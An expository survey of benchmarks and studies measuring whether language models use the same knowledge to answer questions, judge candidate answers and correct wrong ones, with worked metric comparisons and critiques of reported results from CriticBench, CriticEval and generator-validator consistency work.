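# Consistency of a Language Model's Knowledge Across Generation, Critique and Correction

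## Answering, critiquing and correcting as three separate tasks

People use large language models to answer questions, check answers and correct wrong ones. Developers also use these abilities in training. In one common method, a model attempts a problem many times, grades its own attempts, and learns from those it graded well. This works only to the extent that the model applies the knowledge behind its answers when it grades and corrects them. Models often do so only partly, and researchers have spent several years measuring the shortfall.

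*CRITICBENCH* by Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) includes a test prompt about Herman, who feeds the birds half a cup of food every morning and half a cup every afternoon in December, January and February. The question is how much food he needs. When answering, a model gets only the question and should arrive at 90 cups, one for each day. When critiquing, it also gets a worked answer that multiplies one cup by three months to get 3 cups, and it has to say whether that is right. When correcting, it gets the same faulty answer and has to write a better one. A person who had reached 90 unaided would immediately reject the 3 and replace it with 90.

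Language models that can answer a question correctly do not always judge answers to it correctly. In *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 answer trivia questions and then grade answers to them. GPT-4 marked about 7.7% of its own correct answers as something other than correct. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, found higher error rates when models had to pick the better of two responses. Depending on the model, the pick was wrong on 14.9% to 35.2% of the questions that the same model could solve. Random guessing would be wrong on 50%, so the worst model kept less than a third of the advantage over chance that its solving ability should have given it.

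### What each task asks for

Generation means answering a question without being given a candidate answer. Critique means judging a candidate answer from any source. Correction means revising an earlier answer, with or without a critique of it.

Critique can involve up to three tasks. The simplest is judging whether an answer is right or wrong, which researchers usually call verification. A fuller critique also locates the error, and a still fuller one explains it. A model can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. In *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026) gave GPT-4 a worked solution for the tangent of 315 degrees. The solution reaches the correct value, −1, but reverses the signs in the fourth quadrant, giving sine as positive and cosine as negative. GPT-4 explained the mistake correctly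 but placed it in step 3, while the human label placed it in step 2, so the test counted a miss.

That miss may be partly an artefact of numbering. The labels number steps from zero, so the third step is labelled 2, but a model counting from one would call it step 3. In the same experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-5 named the labelled step in only 4.7% to 10.0% of the faulty solutions, and mismatched numbering could explain some of those failures. It does not explain all of them, since in another example from the paper the model was off by three steps. Still, a very low score for locating errors is weak evidence that a model cannot tell a faulty solution from a sound one.

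It also matters whose answer the model is checking. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates candidates that a user proposes from those the model generated itself. When a model checks its own answer, it may rely on the same misconception that caused the error. The share of wrong answers also differs. It can be anything among a user's proposals, but among the model's own answers it is set by the model's accuracy. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, only 20% of its own answers will be wrong when it checks them. This makes self-checking look easier than it is, as the discussion of measures below explains.

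Correction experiments differ in whether the model gets outside information about its answers. With oracle feedback, the experimenter checks the answers against known solutions and either tells the model which are wrong or returns only those for revision. In intrinsic self-correction, the model revises its answers without being told whether they were right. The same skill at repair can produce very different scores in the two settings. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. With an oracle, it revises only the 40 wrong answers, so its score cannot fall below 60, and fixing 10 of them raises it to 70. Without an oracle, it must decide which of the 100 answers to change, and if it fixes the same 10 but spoils 8 correct ones, it scores 62. Intrinsic experiments therefore measure verification as well as repair, while oracle experiments measure only repair.

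A single response can also mix these tasks. Reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before answering, propose candidate answers and check them as they go. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025), a study using Japanese riddles, documents cases in which such a model found the correct solution but kept searching and answered wrongly. Scored as generation, this is a failure to answer, but the thought log shows that the model generated the correct solution and failed at checking it.

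### Two expectations

One idea about how the three tasks should relate is that anyone who can produce the right answer can also recognise and repair a wrong one. West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, base this idea on humans, who nearly always gain a basic understanding before they can produce expert work. They hypothesise that language models do not follow this pattern, because training teaches them directly to reproduce expert-like output, so they may produce it without understanding it.

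Their claim holds for a task if a person who generates as well as the model would do markedly better than the model on a test of understanding. The tests are either selective, where the model picks the correct answer from several candidates, or interrogative, where it answers questions about something it has just written. The researchers measured human performance on the selective tests with paid crowd workers, but for the interrogative tests they only assumed, plausibly, that people can answer simple questions about their own writing almost perfectly.

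The other idea is that checking is easier than solving. Sudoku is the standard example, since filling in a large grid can take a lot of search, while checking a filled one takes a single pass over its rows, columns and boxes. Scientific American's *The Math Mystery That Connects Sudoku, Flight Schedules and Protein Folding* explains that for a large family of problems, computers can verify a proposed solution efficiently, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one. Whether such a way exists is the open question known as P versus NP, and most experts suspect that it does not for the hardest of these problems.

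*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the argument to language models. A model that solves a problem must find a chain of deductions that is coherent from beginning to end, whereas a model that verifies only has to check whether a proposed chain is valid. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes "verifying is easier than generating" as the working premise of several standard methods, including best-of-n, in which a model produces n answers and a checker picks one. But *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even the most powerful models often cannot reliably verify their own outputs.

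The Sudoku comparison fits some cases badly. A completed grid contains everything needed to check it, but the only way to test the bare answer "90 cups" is to do the sum again. Even when a solution shows all its steps, one bad step is enough to reject it, while approving it requires every step to be sound. For simple facts, as Davidson and colleagues point out, "Is Paris the capital of France?" may well be easier than "What is the capital of France?", but this is because recognising a name is easier than recalling it, and no search is involved.

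The two expectations are connected, which makes the failures in the opening examples more puzzling. As Scientific American notes, finding a solution is a good way to verify one. A model that can solve Herman's problem could judge any proposed answer by solving the problem again and comparing results, at least where there is only one right answer. Verification should therefore never be much worse than generation, even if checking offers no shortcuts, and when it is worse, the model has failed to use an ability it has.

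### Why average scores cannot show consistency

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and, when it judges supplied answers to the same 100, gives the right verdict on 70. These scores do not show whether it succeeded on the same questions in both tasks, so they are not enough to conclude that the two skills are well matched.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and judges answers correctly on 70. It can succeed at both tasks on at most 60 questions, because it answers only 60 correctly. It must succeed at both on at least 30, because 60 and 70 add up to 130 and there are only 100 questions. If success at one task is independent of success at the other, the expected overlap is 60% of 70, or 42 questions. The same two averages are therefore compatible with the model judging correctly on anywhere from half to all of the questions it can answer.

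Sun and colleagues found that models that were better at solving problems were also better at judging them on average, consistent with the first expectation, but every model they examined misjudged a substantial share of the problems it could solve. Averages don't show how often this happens, so the paper reports the probability of a wrong judgment given a correct solution.

Zhang and colleagues also tracked results on individual problems. On 400 competition problems, GPT-4 solved 29.8% and assessed 34.5% of the supplied solutions correctly. If the two skills were unrelated, it would be expected to succeed at both on 10.3% of the problems. It correctly assessed the solutions to 61.5% of the problems it had solved, so it succeeded at both on about 18%. That is well above chance, but GPT-4 still misjudged the solutions to more than a third of the problems it had solved.

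Even then, the cause of an association between solving problems and assessing solutions is uncertain. A model tends to solve easy problems, and the solutions supplied for easy problems are probably also less likely to contain errors. If so, a checker that approved every solution without reading it would score better on the problems the model had solved.

### Measuring a checker

Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, rewards a checker that approves every answer. If 80 out of 100 answers are correct, this checker scores 80% without catching a single mistake. When a model checks its own answers this way, the score is misleading, because the model gets the same accuracy as a checker that it got as an answerer, and the two skills appear equal.

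Something close to this happens in practice. On the grade-school half of Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-4 assessed 46.4% of solutions correctly and GPT-5 49.3%. Their separate figures for sound and faulty solutions imply that about 48% of the solutions contained no error, so approving every solution would have scored about the same. GPT-5's overall accuracy doesn't show that it recognised 97.1% of the sound solutions but named the labelled step in only 4.8% of the faulty ones.

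One remedy is to score only the detection of errors. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that are flagged. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, so it is high only when both are high. A checker that approves everything gets zero. However, the F1 expected from random guessing depends on the share of answers that are wrong. Flagging answers by coin flip gives about 0.50 when half are wrong and 0.29 when a fifth are.

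Papers use the name F1 for different quantities. Oh and colleagues compute it on the correct answers, so the score rises when a model approves correct answers. Zhang and colleagues use the name for the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on sound ones. Neither number can be compared with an F1 on detected errors.

Balanced accuracy is a simpler measure that averages the share of right answers approved and the share of wrong answers rejected, so a checker that always gives the same verdict scores 50%. Davidson and colleagues also describe a correction for chance that keeps the original mix of right and wrong answers. It subtracts from a checker's accuracy the accuracy it would get by always giving whichever verdict is correct more often. If 10% of the candidate answers are wrong, a checker needs more than 90% accuracy to score above zero.

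The table applies these measures to an imaginary checker that approves everything and to two real models. It uses the counts that Oh and colleagues published for questions the judging model had answered correctly. PaLM-2 was a 2023 Google model.

| Measure | Approves everything (80% of answers right) | PaLM-2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 78% | 79% |
| Right answers approved | 100% | 91% | 79% |
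| Wrong answers caught | 0% | 16% | 80% |
| F1 on right answers | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| F1 on detected errors | 0 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 53% | 79% |
| Accuracy above always giving the commoner verdict | 0 points | −5 points | +5 points |

PaLM-2 and GPT-4 are level on accuracy, and PaLM-2 is slightly ahead on F1 for right answers. But PaLM-2 caught only 51 of 313 wrong answers, while GPT-4 caught 460 of 578. PaLM-2 also rejected only about 4% of its own correct answers, compared with 7.7% for GPT-4. This is weak evidence that it critiques better, because a model that approves nearly every answer will rarely reject a correct one.

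The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them, and a model may be better at either task. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define the term more narrowly, as the gain in quality when a model generates many answers and they are filtered or reweighted by its own verdicts. For example, if 60 of 100 answers are right, and the model approves 48 of those and 20 of the 40 wrong ones, then 71% of the 68 approved answers are right and the gap is 11 percentage points. If the model approves every answer, filtering changes nothing and the gap is zero.

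## Benchmarks that score one set of questions on all three tasks

To test whether a model uses the same knowledge to answer, judge and correct, an experimenter has to set all three tasks on the same questions. Few have done so. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI took an early step in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), which compared answering with two forms of critique. One was a bare verdict on whether an answer has flaws, which they called discrimination, and the other was a written comment naming a flaw.

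The main task in Saunders and colleagues' work was to summarise one aspect of a passage. In one example, the passage is about a quiet king who does every job himself, and the question is where the story is set. The sample answer is a medieval kingdom, but according to the sample critique the setting is a video game, since the passage ends with thanks to "Minecraft Steve". Saunders and colleagues used human demonstrations to train each model on answering, judging and criticising together. If a model could detect a flaw when judging, it should therefore also have been able to use that knowledge when writing a critique.

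### One scale for answers, verdicts and critiques

The researchers compared the three tasks on a common scale by scoring answer quality. The model wrote two answers to a question. The generation score was the average quality of the model's answers, and the discrimination score was the quality of the answer that the model's verdicts favoured. For critique, the model commented on each answer, and a person judged whether the comment was valid and how serious the flaw was. The critique score was the quality of the answer with the milder flaw.

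The gaps are differences between these scores. In a hypothetical example, 60% of single answers are right, compared with 72% of answers chosen by verdict and 66% of those chosen by critique. Choosing by verdict therefore adds 12 points to the generation score, and choosing by critique adds 6. The 6-point difference between these gains is the gap between discrimination and critique. A perfect chooser would reach 84%, because both answers would be wrong 16% of the time.

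Comparing two answers to the same question has an advantage over plain accuracy, because detecting that a question is hard doesn't raise a model's score. Song and colleagues later defined a narrower generation-verification gap, which also measures a checker by the improvement it brings.

On every task the models could do at all, choosing an answer by verdict or by critique worked better than taking a single answer. Verdicts worked better than critiques on the summaries and on 3-SAT, a puzzle of finding true and false values that satisfy a logical formula, but worse on adding six-digit numbers and on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions.

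The gap between verdicts and critiques did not clearly close as models grew. On the summaries, it stayed about the same across five models of increasing capability. On most of the artificial tasks, it may have narrowed with size, but on RACE it widened. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not put into a critique.

That conclusion is plausible for the summaries, but the gap has other possible causes. The researchers point out that a model might recognise the style of a particular human writer in its training data and learn that this writer's summaries tend to have flaws, without knowing what is wrong with a given summary. There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because a critique can be a guess and the human check discards false guesses. The check therefore adds information about what is true that a bare verdict doesn't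 get, which may partly explain why critiques did better on addition and RACE.

The human judgments used as the standard were themselves unreliable. In a separate experiment, people found something to criticise in 54% of model-written summaries when working alone and in 78% when they could see critiques from a model. People working alone evidently missed many flaws, so a score based on their judgment leaves out those flaws.

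Saunders and colleagues also trained the models to revise answers, but did not measure revision on the same scale. Larger models improved their summaries by revising them, while the smallest hardly improved theirs. Revising with a critique worked better than revising directly only when the model first chose the best of several critiques. Choosing the best of eight direct revisions seemed to work at least as well, which suggests that a model did not need to describe a flaw to fix it.

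### How CriticBench works

The CriticBench benchmark, which Lin and colleagues published at a computational linguistics conference in August 2024, scores models on generation, critique and correction using the same 3,825 questions, taken from 15 existing datasets. The questions cover five domains: mathematics (1,304 questions), commonsense (1,129), symbolic reasoning (646), coding (464) and algorithmic tasks (282). Overall scores therefore depend heavily on mathematics and commonsense. An algorithmic question might ask the model to repeat a phrase four times while dropping certain words on the odd repetitions.

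Eight models wrote the answers that all the tested models then judged and corrected. Three were versions of Meta's LLaMa-2, three were versions of Vicuna, a chat model built on the LLaMa family, and two were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers kept one answer per question, so every model was given the same 3,825 answers and the models can be compared with one another. As a result, the eight models mostly judged answers written by other models, and models outside that group, such as Microsoft's Phi-2, were never given their own answers. Two of the prompts nonetheless instructed every model to review "your previous answer".

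The researchers labelled the answers using both GPT-4 and a rule that compared option letters with the answer key, and people settled the disagreements. For example, one question asks how long two machines, making a yo-yo every 6 and every 9 minutes, will take to produce ten between them. The supplied solution works out 120 minutes but then selects option C, 36 minutes, which is the correct answer. The rule marked the solution correct, while GPT-4 marked it wrong because of the reasoning, and a human reviewer agreed with GPT-4. GPT-4's part in the labelling may have given it some advantage when the researchers later tested it as a judge.

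CriticBench tested 17 models, including two specialist critics that took only the judging task. In that task, a model had to say whether the supplied answer was right, so its "critique" is verification in practice. Lin and colleagues chose a right-or-wrong verdict because more detailed scoring would need either expensive human graders or GPT-4, which could not fairly grade itself. They scored verdicts by F1 on detected errors, and answers and corrections by accuracy.

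Each model critiqued an answer before correcting it, and the correction prompt included the model's own critique. A mistaken verdict could therefore lead the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In another condition, models corrected only the answers that an oracle had identified as wrong.

### What the overall scores show

The table gives results for the two strongest models and for Phi-2, a small model with 2.7 billion parameters. "With examples" means the prompt contained worked examples of the task. The last column shows what a model would score without any skill, by deciding each verdict with a coin flip or leaving every supplied answer unchanged.

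| Task and prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Phi-2 | No skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering (accuracy, %) | 76.15 | 64.21 | 43.74 | – |
| Judging, verdict only (F1, %) | 81.65 | 69.96 | 40.45 | 50.80 |
| Judging, analysis first (F1, %) | 78.89 | 51.51 | 29.31 | 50.80 |
| Judging, with examples (F1, %) | 86.19 | 60.17 | 27.92 | 50.80 |
| Correcting, no examples (accuracy, %) | 56.42 | 46.89 | 17.41 | 48.37 |
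| Correcting, with examples (accuracy, %) | 69.83 | 51.24 | 37.67 | 48.37 |
| Correcting, with examples and oracle (accuracy, %) | 74.98 | 61.03 | 50.04 | 48.37 |

GPT-4 had the highest score in every row. Phi-2 answered slightly better than the 13-billion-parameter LLaMa-2, which scored 42.68%, but was worse at judging and correcting answers. Lin and colleagues suggest that Phi-2's training had concentrated on answering. A developer who compared only the answering scores of these two models would have picked Phi-2, the one that was worse at checking answers.

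GPT-4's figures in the first and fourth rows can't be compared directly to show that it judged better than it answered, because one is an accuracy and the other an F1, and the two have different no-skill levels. The coin-flip baseline for F1 is also easy to beat. Since 51.63% of the supplied answers were wrong, a checker that called every answer wrong would score an F1 of about 68%. With examples in the prompt, only GPT-4 scored higher than that.

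A model can also score below the coin flip while judging better than chance. Vicuna-13b scored 41.94% when asked only for a verdict. It called just 22% of the answers wrong, but these two figures imply that about 70% of the answers it flagged really were wrong, well above the 52% expected from flagging at random. Its score was low mostly because it flagged so few answers. When the prompt asked for an analysis first, it flagged even fewer, only 4.8%.

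In the correction task, most models made the answers less accurate overall. When given examples in the prompt, only GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Mixtral raised accuracy above the initial 48.37%. Much of the difficulty was in deciding which answers to change, since telling models which ones were wrong raised GPT-4's score by 5 points, GPT-3.5's by 10 and Phi-2's by 12.

Even with an oracle, GPT-4 fixed only about 52% of the wrong answers, GPT-3.5 about 25% and Phi-2 about 3%. Phi-2 scored 50.04% in the oracle condition, which is higher than its score for answering, but nearly all of that 50.04% came from correct answers that other models had written and Phi-2 could not change.

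Lin and colleagues report that the stronger models, from the largest LLaMa-2 upwards, scored lower with an oracle than when answering afresh, even though the oracle condition gave them nearly half of the correct answers. The researchers attribute this to the models being misled by seeing a wrong answer.

The evidence for this is better for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4. The paper also reports answering scores by domain, and weighting those by the number of questions gives GPT-4 74.3% rather than 76.15%, which is no longer higher than its score with an oracle. The same calculation gives GPT-3.5 62.7%, still above the 61.03% it reached with an oracle. Even if GPT-3.5 correctly answered every question for which the supplied answer was correct, it must have answered at least 28% of the remaining questions correctly to reach 62.7%. When shown wrong answers to those remaining questions, it corrected about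 25%. The chat version of the largest LLaMa-2 is an exception, since it did better with an oracle than when answering from scratch.

Further training can improve a model at one task while making it worse at another. At all three sizes, the chat versions of LLaMa-2, which Meta had trained further on human preferences, judged answers better than the base versions when both were given examples. At the largest size, F1 for judging rose from 53.39% to 64.27%, while answering accuracy fell from 57.61% to 51.53%. The chat versions also corrected better in the oracle condition. Without an oracle, all three corrected worse than their base versions, although Lin and colleagues write that the training consistently helped correction. This is possibly because the chat models judge more answers wrong, including correct ones, and then change them for the worse.

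### Do the three scores rise together?

Lin and colleagues found that answering and judging are linearly related across models and improve at almost the same rate. They describe the relation between answering and correcting as less pronounced. They add that a model may be able to tell right answers from wrong ones without being able to correct the wrong ones.

The published scores give a somewhat different picture. Across the 15 models that took all three tasks with examples, answering correlates at about 0.80 with judging and about 0.87 with correcting. Without GPT-4, which is far ahead of the rest, the correlations are 0.67 and 0.84. Correcting therefore tracks answering at least as closely as judging does, but with a shallower slope. A model that scores one percentage point higher than another in answering tends to score about 0.9 points higher in judging and only about 0.55 points higher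 in correcting.

The test's design can explain part of that shallow slope. Every model started from answers that were 48.37% right, and even a weak model keeps many of the correct ones. Apart from GPT-4, the models' answering scores range from 32% to 64%, but their correction scores range only from 38% to 51%. The near-equal rates for answering and judging mean little, because a point of F1 and a point of accuracy are different units.

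### Success and failure on the same questions

Averages cannot show whether a model succeeds on the same questions in each task, so Lin and colleagues tallied which tasks each of eight models got right on each question. The table gives their three clearest groups, with two ratios calculated from the published figures. The "kept" column is the number of questions a model got right in all three tasks divided by the number it answered correctly. The last column shows how often a model's verdict was right on the questions it could neither answer nor correct.

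| Model | All three right | Only the verdict right | All three wrong | Kept | Verdict right where the rest failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa-2-7b | 16.6% | 20.6% | 46.2% | 48% | 31% |
| Vicuna-7b | 21.5% | 17.8% | 50.2% | 67% | 26% |
| LLaMa-2-13b | 35.1% | 12.1% | 46.0% | 82% | 21% |
| Vicuna-13b | 34.0% | 14.6% | 41.8% | 85% | 26% |
| Vicuna-33b | 28.2% | 21.9% | 36.4% | 62% | 38% |
| LLaMa-2-70b | 38.7% | 13.9% | 28.0% | 67% | 33% |
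| GPT-3.5 | 52.8% | 8.3% | 22.9% | 82% | 27% |
| GPT-4 | 70.1% | 7.1% | 15.1% | 92% | 32% |

The paper does not state whose answers this tally covers, but they are probably each model's own. The eight models are the same eight that wrote the supplied answers. GPT-4 got all three tasks right on 70.1% of the questions, which would be impossible on the shared set of answers, where it got correction right on only 69.83%.

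The share of questions with all three tasks right rises from 16.6% for the smallest LLaMa-2 to 70.1% for GPT-4, though it drops between the 13- and 33-billion-parameter Vicunas. Lin and colleagues conclude that consistency rises with model size, but a model that answers more questions correctly also has more chances to succeed at all three tasks. The "kept" column adjusts for this and shows a much weaker trend with size. LLaMa-2-70b kept 67% of its correct answers through judging and correction, while the 13-billion-parameter version kept 82%. GPT-4 was still the most consistent of the eight models, so capability may well help, but eight models do not establish a steady improvement with size.

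A high "kept" figure can also have a dull cause, since a model that approves and keeps all its own answers would score 100%.

### Do lone correct verdicts reveal hidden knowledge?

Every model had some questions on which its verdict was right but its answer and correction were wrong. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that models have considerable knowledge that they do not express when answering or correcting.

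Chance alone could produce a group of questions on which a model gets only the verdict right. If a model knows nothing about 30% of the questions, it will almost always fail to answer or correct them, at least where the answer is open-ended. But a verdict has only two possible values, so guessing would get about half of them right. About 15% of the whole set would then fall into this group. The observed shares run from 7.1% to 21.9%.

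All eight models' verdicts were less accurate than a coin flip on the questions they could neither answer nor correct, with accuracy ranging from 21% to 38%. If the models were judging their own answers, this is because every answer in this group was wrong, and a model that tends to approve answers will misjudge most of them.

A better test of knowledge is whether a model objects to its wrong answers more often than to its right ones. On the same assumption, GPT-4 passes this test. It approved at least 92% of its correct answers, so it objected to at most 8% of them, compared with about 30% or more of its wrong answers. The results don't show that LLaMa-2-7b passes, because it objected to at least 31% of its wrong answers but may have objected to as many as 52% of its right ones.

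GPT-4 thus had some information about its errors, but this does not show that it knew the correct answers. A person can reject an implausible population figure for a town without knowing the true one. Lin and colleagues also say that people can identify errors without necessarily knowing the correct answer.

Lin and colleagues also found a reverse pattern, which they call counterintuitive. On some questions a model answered correctly and gave a correct revised answer, but got the verdict wrong. For GPT-4 these are at most 7.7% of the questions, because the three groups in the table account for the rest. If the answers it judged were its own, the model gave a right answer, called it wrong, and then gave a right answer again when asked to revise. That is inconsistent, although it did not damage the final answer. Oh and colleagues counted the same kind of false alarm when GPT-4 rejected its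 own correct trivia answers.

### When models judge one another

Lin and colleagues also compared each model's verdicts on its own answers with other models' verdicts on the same answers. Strong models were consistently better judges than weak ones. Weak models' answers were easier to judge, which the researchers attribute to their mistakes being more obvious.

Part of the difference may come from the measure, because a coin flip gets a higher F1 when more of the answers are wrong. Its F1 would be about 57% for LLaMa-2-7b, which got 66% of the benchmark's questions wrong, and about 32% for GPT-4, which got 24% wrong.

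Comparing two judges on the same model's answers avoids this problem. Surprisingly, some weaker models judged a stronger model's answers nearly as well as the stronger model did, or even better. UltraCM, one of the two specialist critics, nearly matched GPT-4 on GPT-4's answers with only 13 billion parameters. A weaker model can evidently help check a stronger model's answers. This may be because it does not share the error behind a wrong answer, but the benchmark did not vary authorship in a way that could test this explanation separately.

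### Other benchmarks

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report a different ordering of the tasks in *CRITICEVAL*, which asked models for written critiques as well as scores. Its nine tasks include summarising, translating, chat, mathematics and coding. Models gave feedback on a single response, compared two responses, corrected a response given feedback on it, and rated feedback written by other models. GPT-4 scored the written output from the first three of these activities from 1 to 10, with a human-edited reference fixed at 8.

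On those marks, 12 of the 13 models in the main results did best at correction, then feedback, then comparison. GPT-3.5-turbo, for example, scored 7.55, 5.21 and 4.92. The exception was GPT-4-turbo, which scored between 7.69 and 7.89 on all three. It may have benefited from having drafted the reference critiques, which people then revised.

Correction thus seems the easiest task here, whereas in CriticBench most models made the supplied answers worse. The results differ partly because CRITICEVAL gave the models feedback, so they did not have to find every flaw themselves, and partly because its correction scores cover only five of the nine tasks. Those five exclude mathematics and coding, where Lan and colleagues found feedback harder. For these two tasks, they measured correction by whether the result was right, and GPT-4-turbo succeeded on 69.67% and the smallest LLaMa-2 on 21%. The two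 models' correction scores on the other five tasks were much closer, at 7.69 and 6.02.

A second measure gives stronger evidence for ranking comparison low. It counted a preference only if the model picked the better response in both orders of presentation. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Six of the 13 models scored below that, two of them at 5.33%, which suggests that these models often chose by position rather than content. Lan and colleagues also found that good responses were harder to critique than poor ones. They did not score the models' own answers to the questions, so their results cannot show whether a model failed to use knowledge it had.

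Newer benchmarks mostly merge the tasks that CriticBench scored separately. *RealCritic* (2025) scores a critique by whether the resulting correction is right, both for a model's own answers and for those of others. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) does much the same and adds a stricter test, in which the model must also identify the first wrong step. This is a sensible way to test whether a critique is useful in practice. But a model that identifies an error and can't correct it gets no credit, just like a model that missed the error.

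*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares many self-correction methods on commonsense, mathematics and coding, and reports each model's accuracy before and after correction. These figures show whether a method helped, but they do not separate failures in judging an answer from failures in correcting it.

No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to score answering, judging and correcting separately on one set of questions. The item-by-item figures for all three tasks come from models released in 2023, so we cannot infer from them how consistent today's far more capable models are.

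## Tests of whether a model agrees with its own answers

CriticBench compared every answer and verdict with a known solution. Another kind of test needs no answer key. A model answers a question, and the experimenter then shows the same model that answer in a fresh prompt and asks whether it is right. The experimenter only has to compare the two responses, so the method works even for questions nobody has solved. But it measures agreement rather than correctness, so a model that gives a wrong answer and then approves it still passes.

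Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) report in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* that in September 2023, ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8?" with 15, but replied "False" when asked whether 7+8=15 was true or false. They call agreement between a model's answers and its judgments of those answers generator-validator consistency.

### Stopping a model from passing by always saying yes

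A model that approved everything would score 100% on the simplest version of this test. Li and colleagues prevented this in two ways. In some tasks, they randomly asked the model for either a correct or an incorrect answer, so a consistent model had to approve the first kind and reject the second. In others, they had the model choose between two texts in random order. For example, the model rewrote a sentence to be funnier, then picked the funnier of the original and the rewrite. With either method, a model that always gives the same reply scores about 50%.

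In one task, the model must change one number on the left of an equation such as 4×19 + 3×11 = 109 to make the total 52. Changing the 4 to a 1 would work. In a sample response, Alpaca-30B, an open model from the LLaMa family, produced 4×7 + 3×11, which equals 61. Its verdict was then that this did not equal 52. This answer and verdict count as inconsistent if the prompt asked for 52, even though the verdict is right, but as consistent if the prompt asked for any total except 52. An inconsistent pair therefore shows that there was an error, but not whether it was in the answer or the verdict.

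The table gives the percentage of consistent pairs in tests that Li and colleagues ran in June 2023. The GPT models gave the same stock reply to every harmful question, so the researchers left out those scores.

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | text-davinci-003 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 75.6 | 67.7 | 84.4 | 53.9 |
| Changing one number in an equation | 62.0 | 66.0 | 60.0 | 50.2 |
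| Keeping to an assigned persona | 52.0 | 79.6 | 68.0 | 49.0 |
| Trivia | 95.3 | 89.6 | 86.9 | 79.9 |
| Rewriting in a given style | 94.3 | 92.6 | 85.7 | 74.6 |
| Replying harmlessly to harmful questions | – | – | – | 51.6 |
| Average | 75.8 | 79.1 | 77.0 | 59.9 |

GPT-4's agreement with its own answers averaged 76%, but it was near perfect on trivia and style and near chance on personas. GPT-4 scored below GPT-3.5 only because of the persona task, without which GPT-4 would average 82% and GPT-3.5 79%. Li and colleagues also found that models tended to be more consistent on tasks where they were more accurate.

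### Disagreement and calibration

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reached the more favourable conclusion in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that models were fairly well calibrated about their own answers. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it rates as 70% likely to be right should be right.

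A well-calibrated model can still reject its own answer. Suppose it assigns probabilities of 45%, 30% and 25% to three possible answers to a question. It should give the first, which is the most likely to be right. But if asked in a fresh prompt whether that answer is right, it should answer no, because the answer is more likely wrong than right. A yes-or-no test counts this as an inconsistency, even though both responses fit the same probabilities.

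Li and colleagues avoided this problem in the trivia task by having the model write one correct and one misleading answer, then choose between them. It can still arise in their arithmetic tasks, which ask for a true-or-false verdict. But it can't explain ChatGPT's response to 7+8, because a model that reliably produces 15 should also accept it as correct.

### Training a model to agree with itself

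Li and colleagues also trained Alpaca-30B to be more consistent, without using reference answers. They had it generate answers and judge them, discarded every answer-judgment pair that disagreed, and trained it on the rest. They then repeated the process with responses from the newly trained model.

Average consistency rose from 60% to 93% after two rounds of training. The starting figure is 65% if the untrained model reasons step by step on the two arithmetic tasks, as it did in the comparison below. When the researchers trained on all the pairs without filtering them, consistency was only 63%, so the improvement came from the filtering.

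Accuracy also rose, but its gains did not match those in consistency. The accuracy figures in the table are averages over the six tasks, calculated from the published scores. GPT-4 graded the answers for three of the tasks.

| | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (%) | 65.1 | 85.9 | 93.0 | 94.1 |
| Accuracy of answers (%) | 63.9 | 76.4 | 77.5 | 73.9 |
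| Accuracy of verdicts (%) | 79.9 | 87.2 | 88.3 | 88.4 |

Much of the improvement in answers came from the persona task, where accuracy doubled from 42% to 84%. Trivia answers barely improved, from 66% to 68%.

Between the first and third rounds, consistency on the equation task rose from 82% to 97%, while the accuracy of the answers fell from 63% to 48%. If both figures describe the same kind of answers, the model must have approved a large share of its own wrong ones. Yet its verdicts on a separate set of labelled answers were still 96% accurate. This could reflect an own-error effect, in which the model is more likely to accept a wrong answer because it produced it, but Li and colleagues did not test for that.

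Filtering improves the training data when the model's wrong answers and wrong verdicts fall on different questions. On arithmetic, 66% of the answers and 72% of the verdicts were right before filtering. If the errors were independent, both would be right in 48% of pairs and both wrong in 10%. Filtering keeps only these consistent pairs, so 83% of the remaining answers would be right. Li and colleagues measured 83% for the answers, but they also measured 91% for the verdicts, which this calculation does not explain.

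On trivia, filtering the data raised the answers' average overlap with the correct wording only from 0.39 to 0.41. This may be because the model was choosing between two answers it had written itself, and both could be wrong.

### Comparing scores for all candidate answers

Li and colleagues' test covers only the answers a model gives. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model should also be consistent about answers it is unlikely to give, because people use models to judge answers from many sources. The paper therefore compares two scores for every candidate answer.

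The validator score comes from a prompt that asks whether the candidate answer is right. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". The generator score comes from a prompt that asks for an answer. If the model gives the candidate a probability p, the score is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). In practice, the researchers use only the candidate's first token, which is a word or part of a word. They then calculate the Pearson correlation between the two scores, which is 1 if they rise together along a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation.

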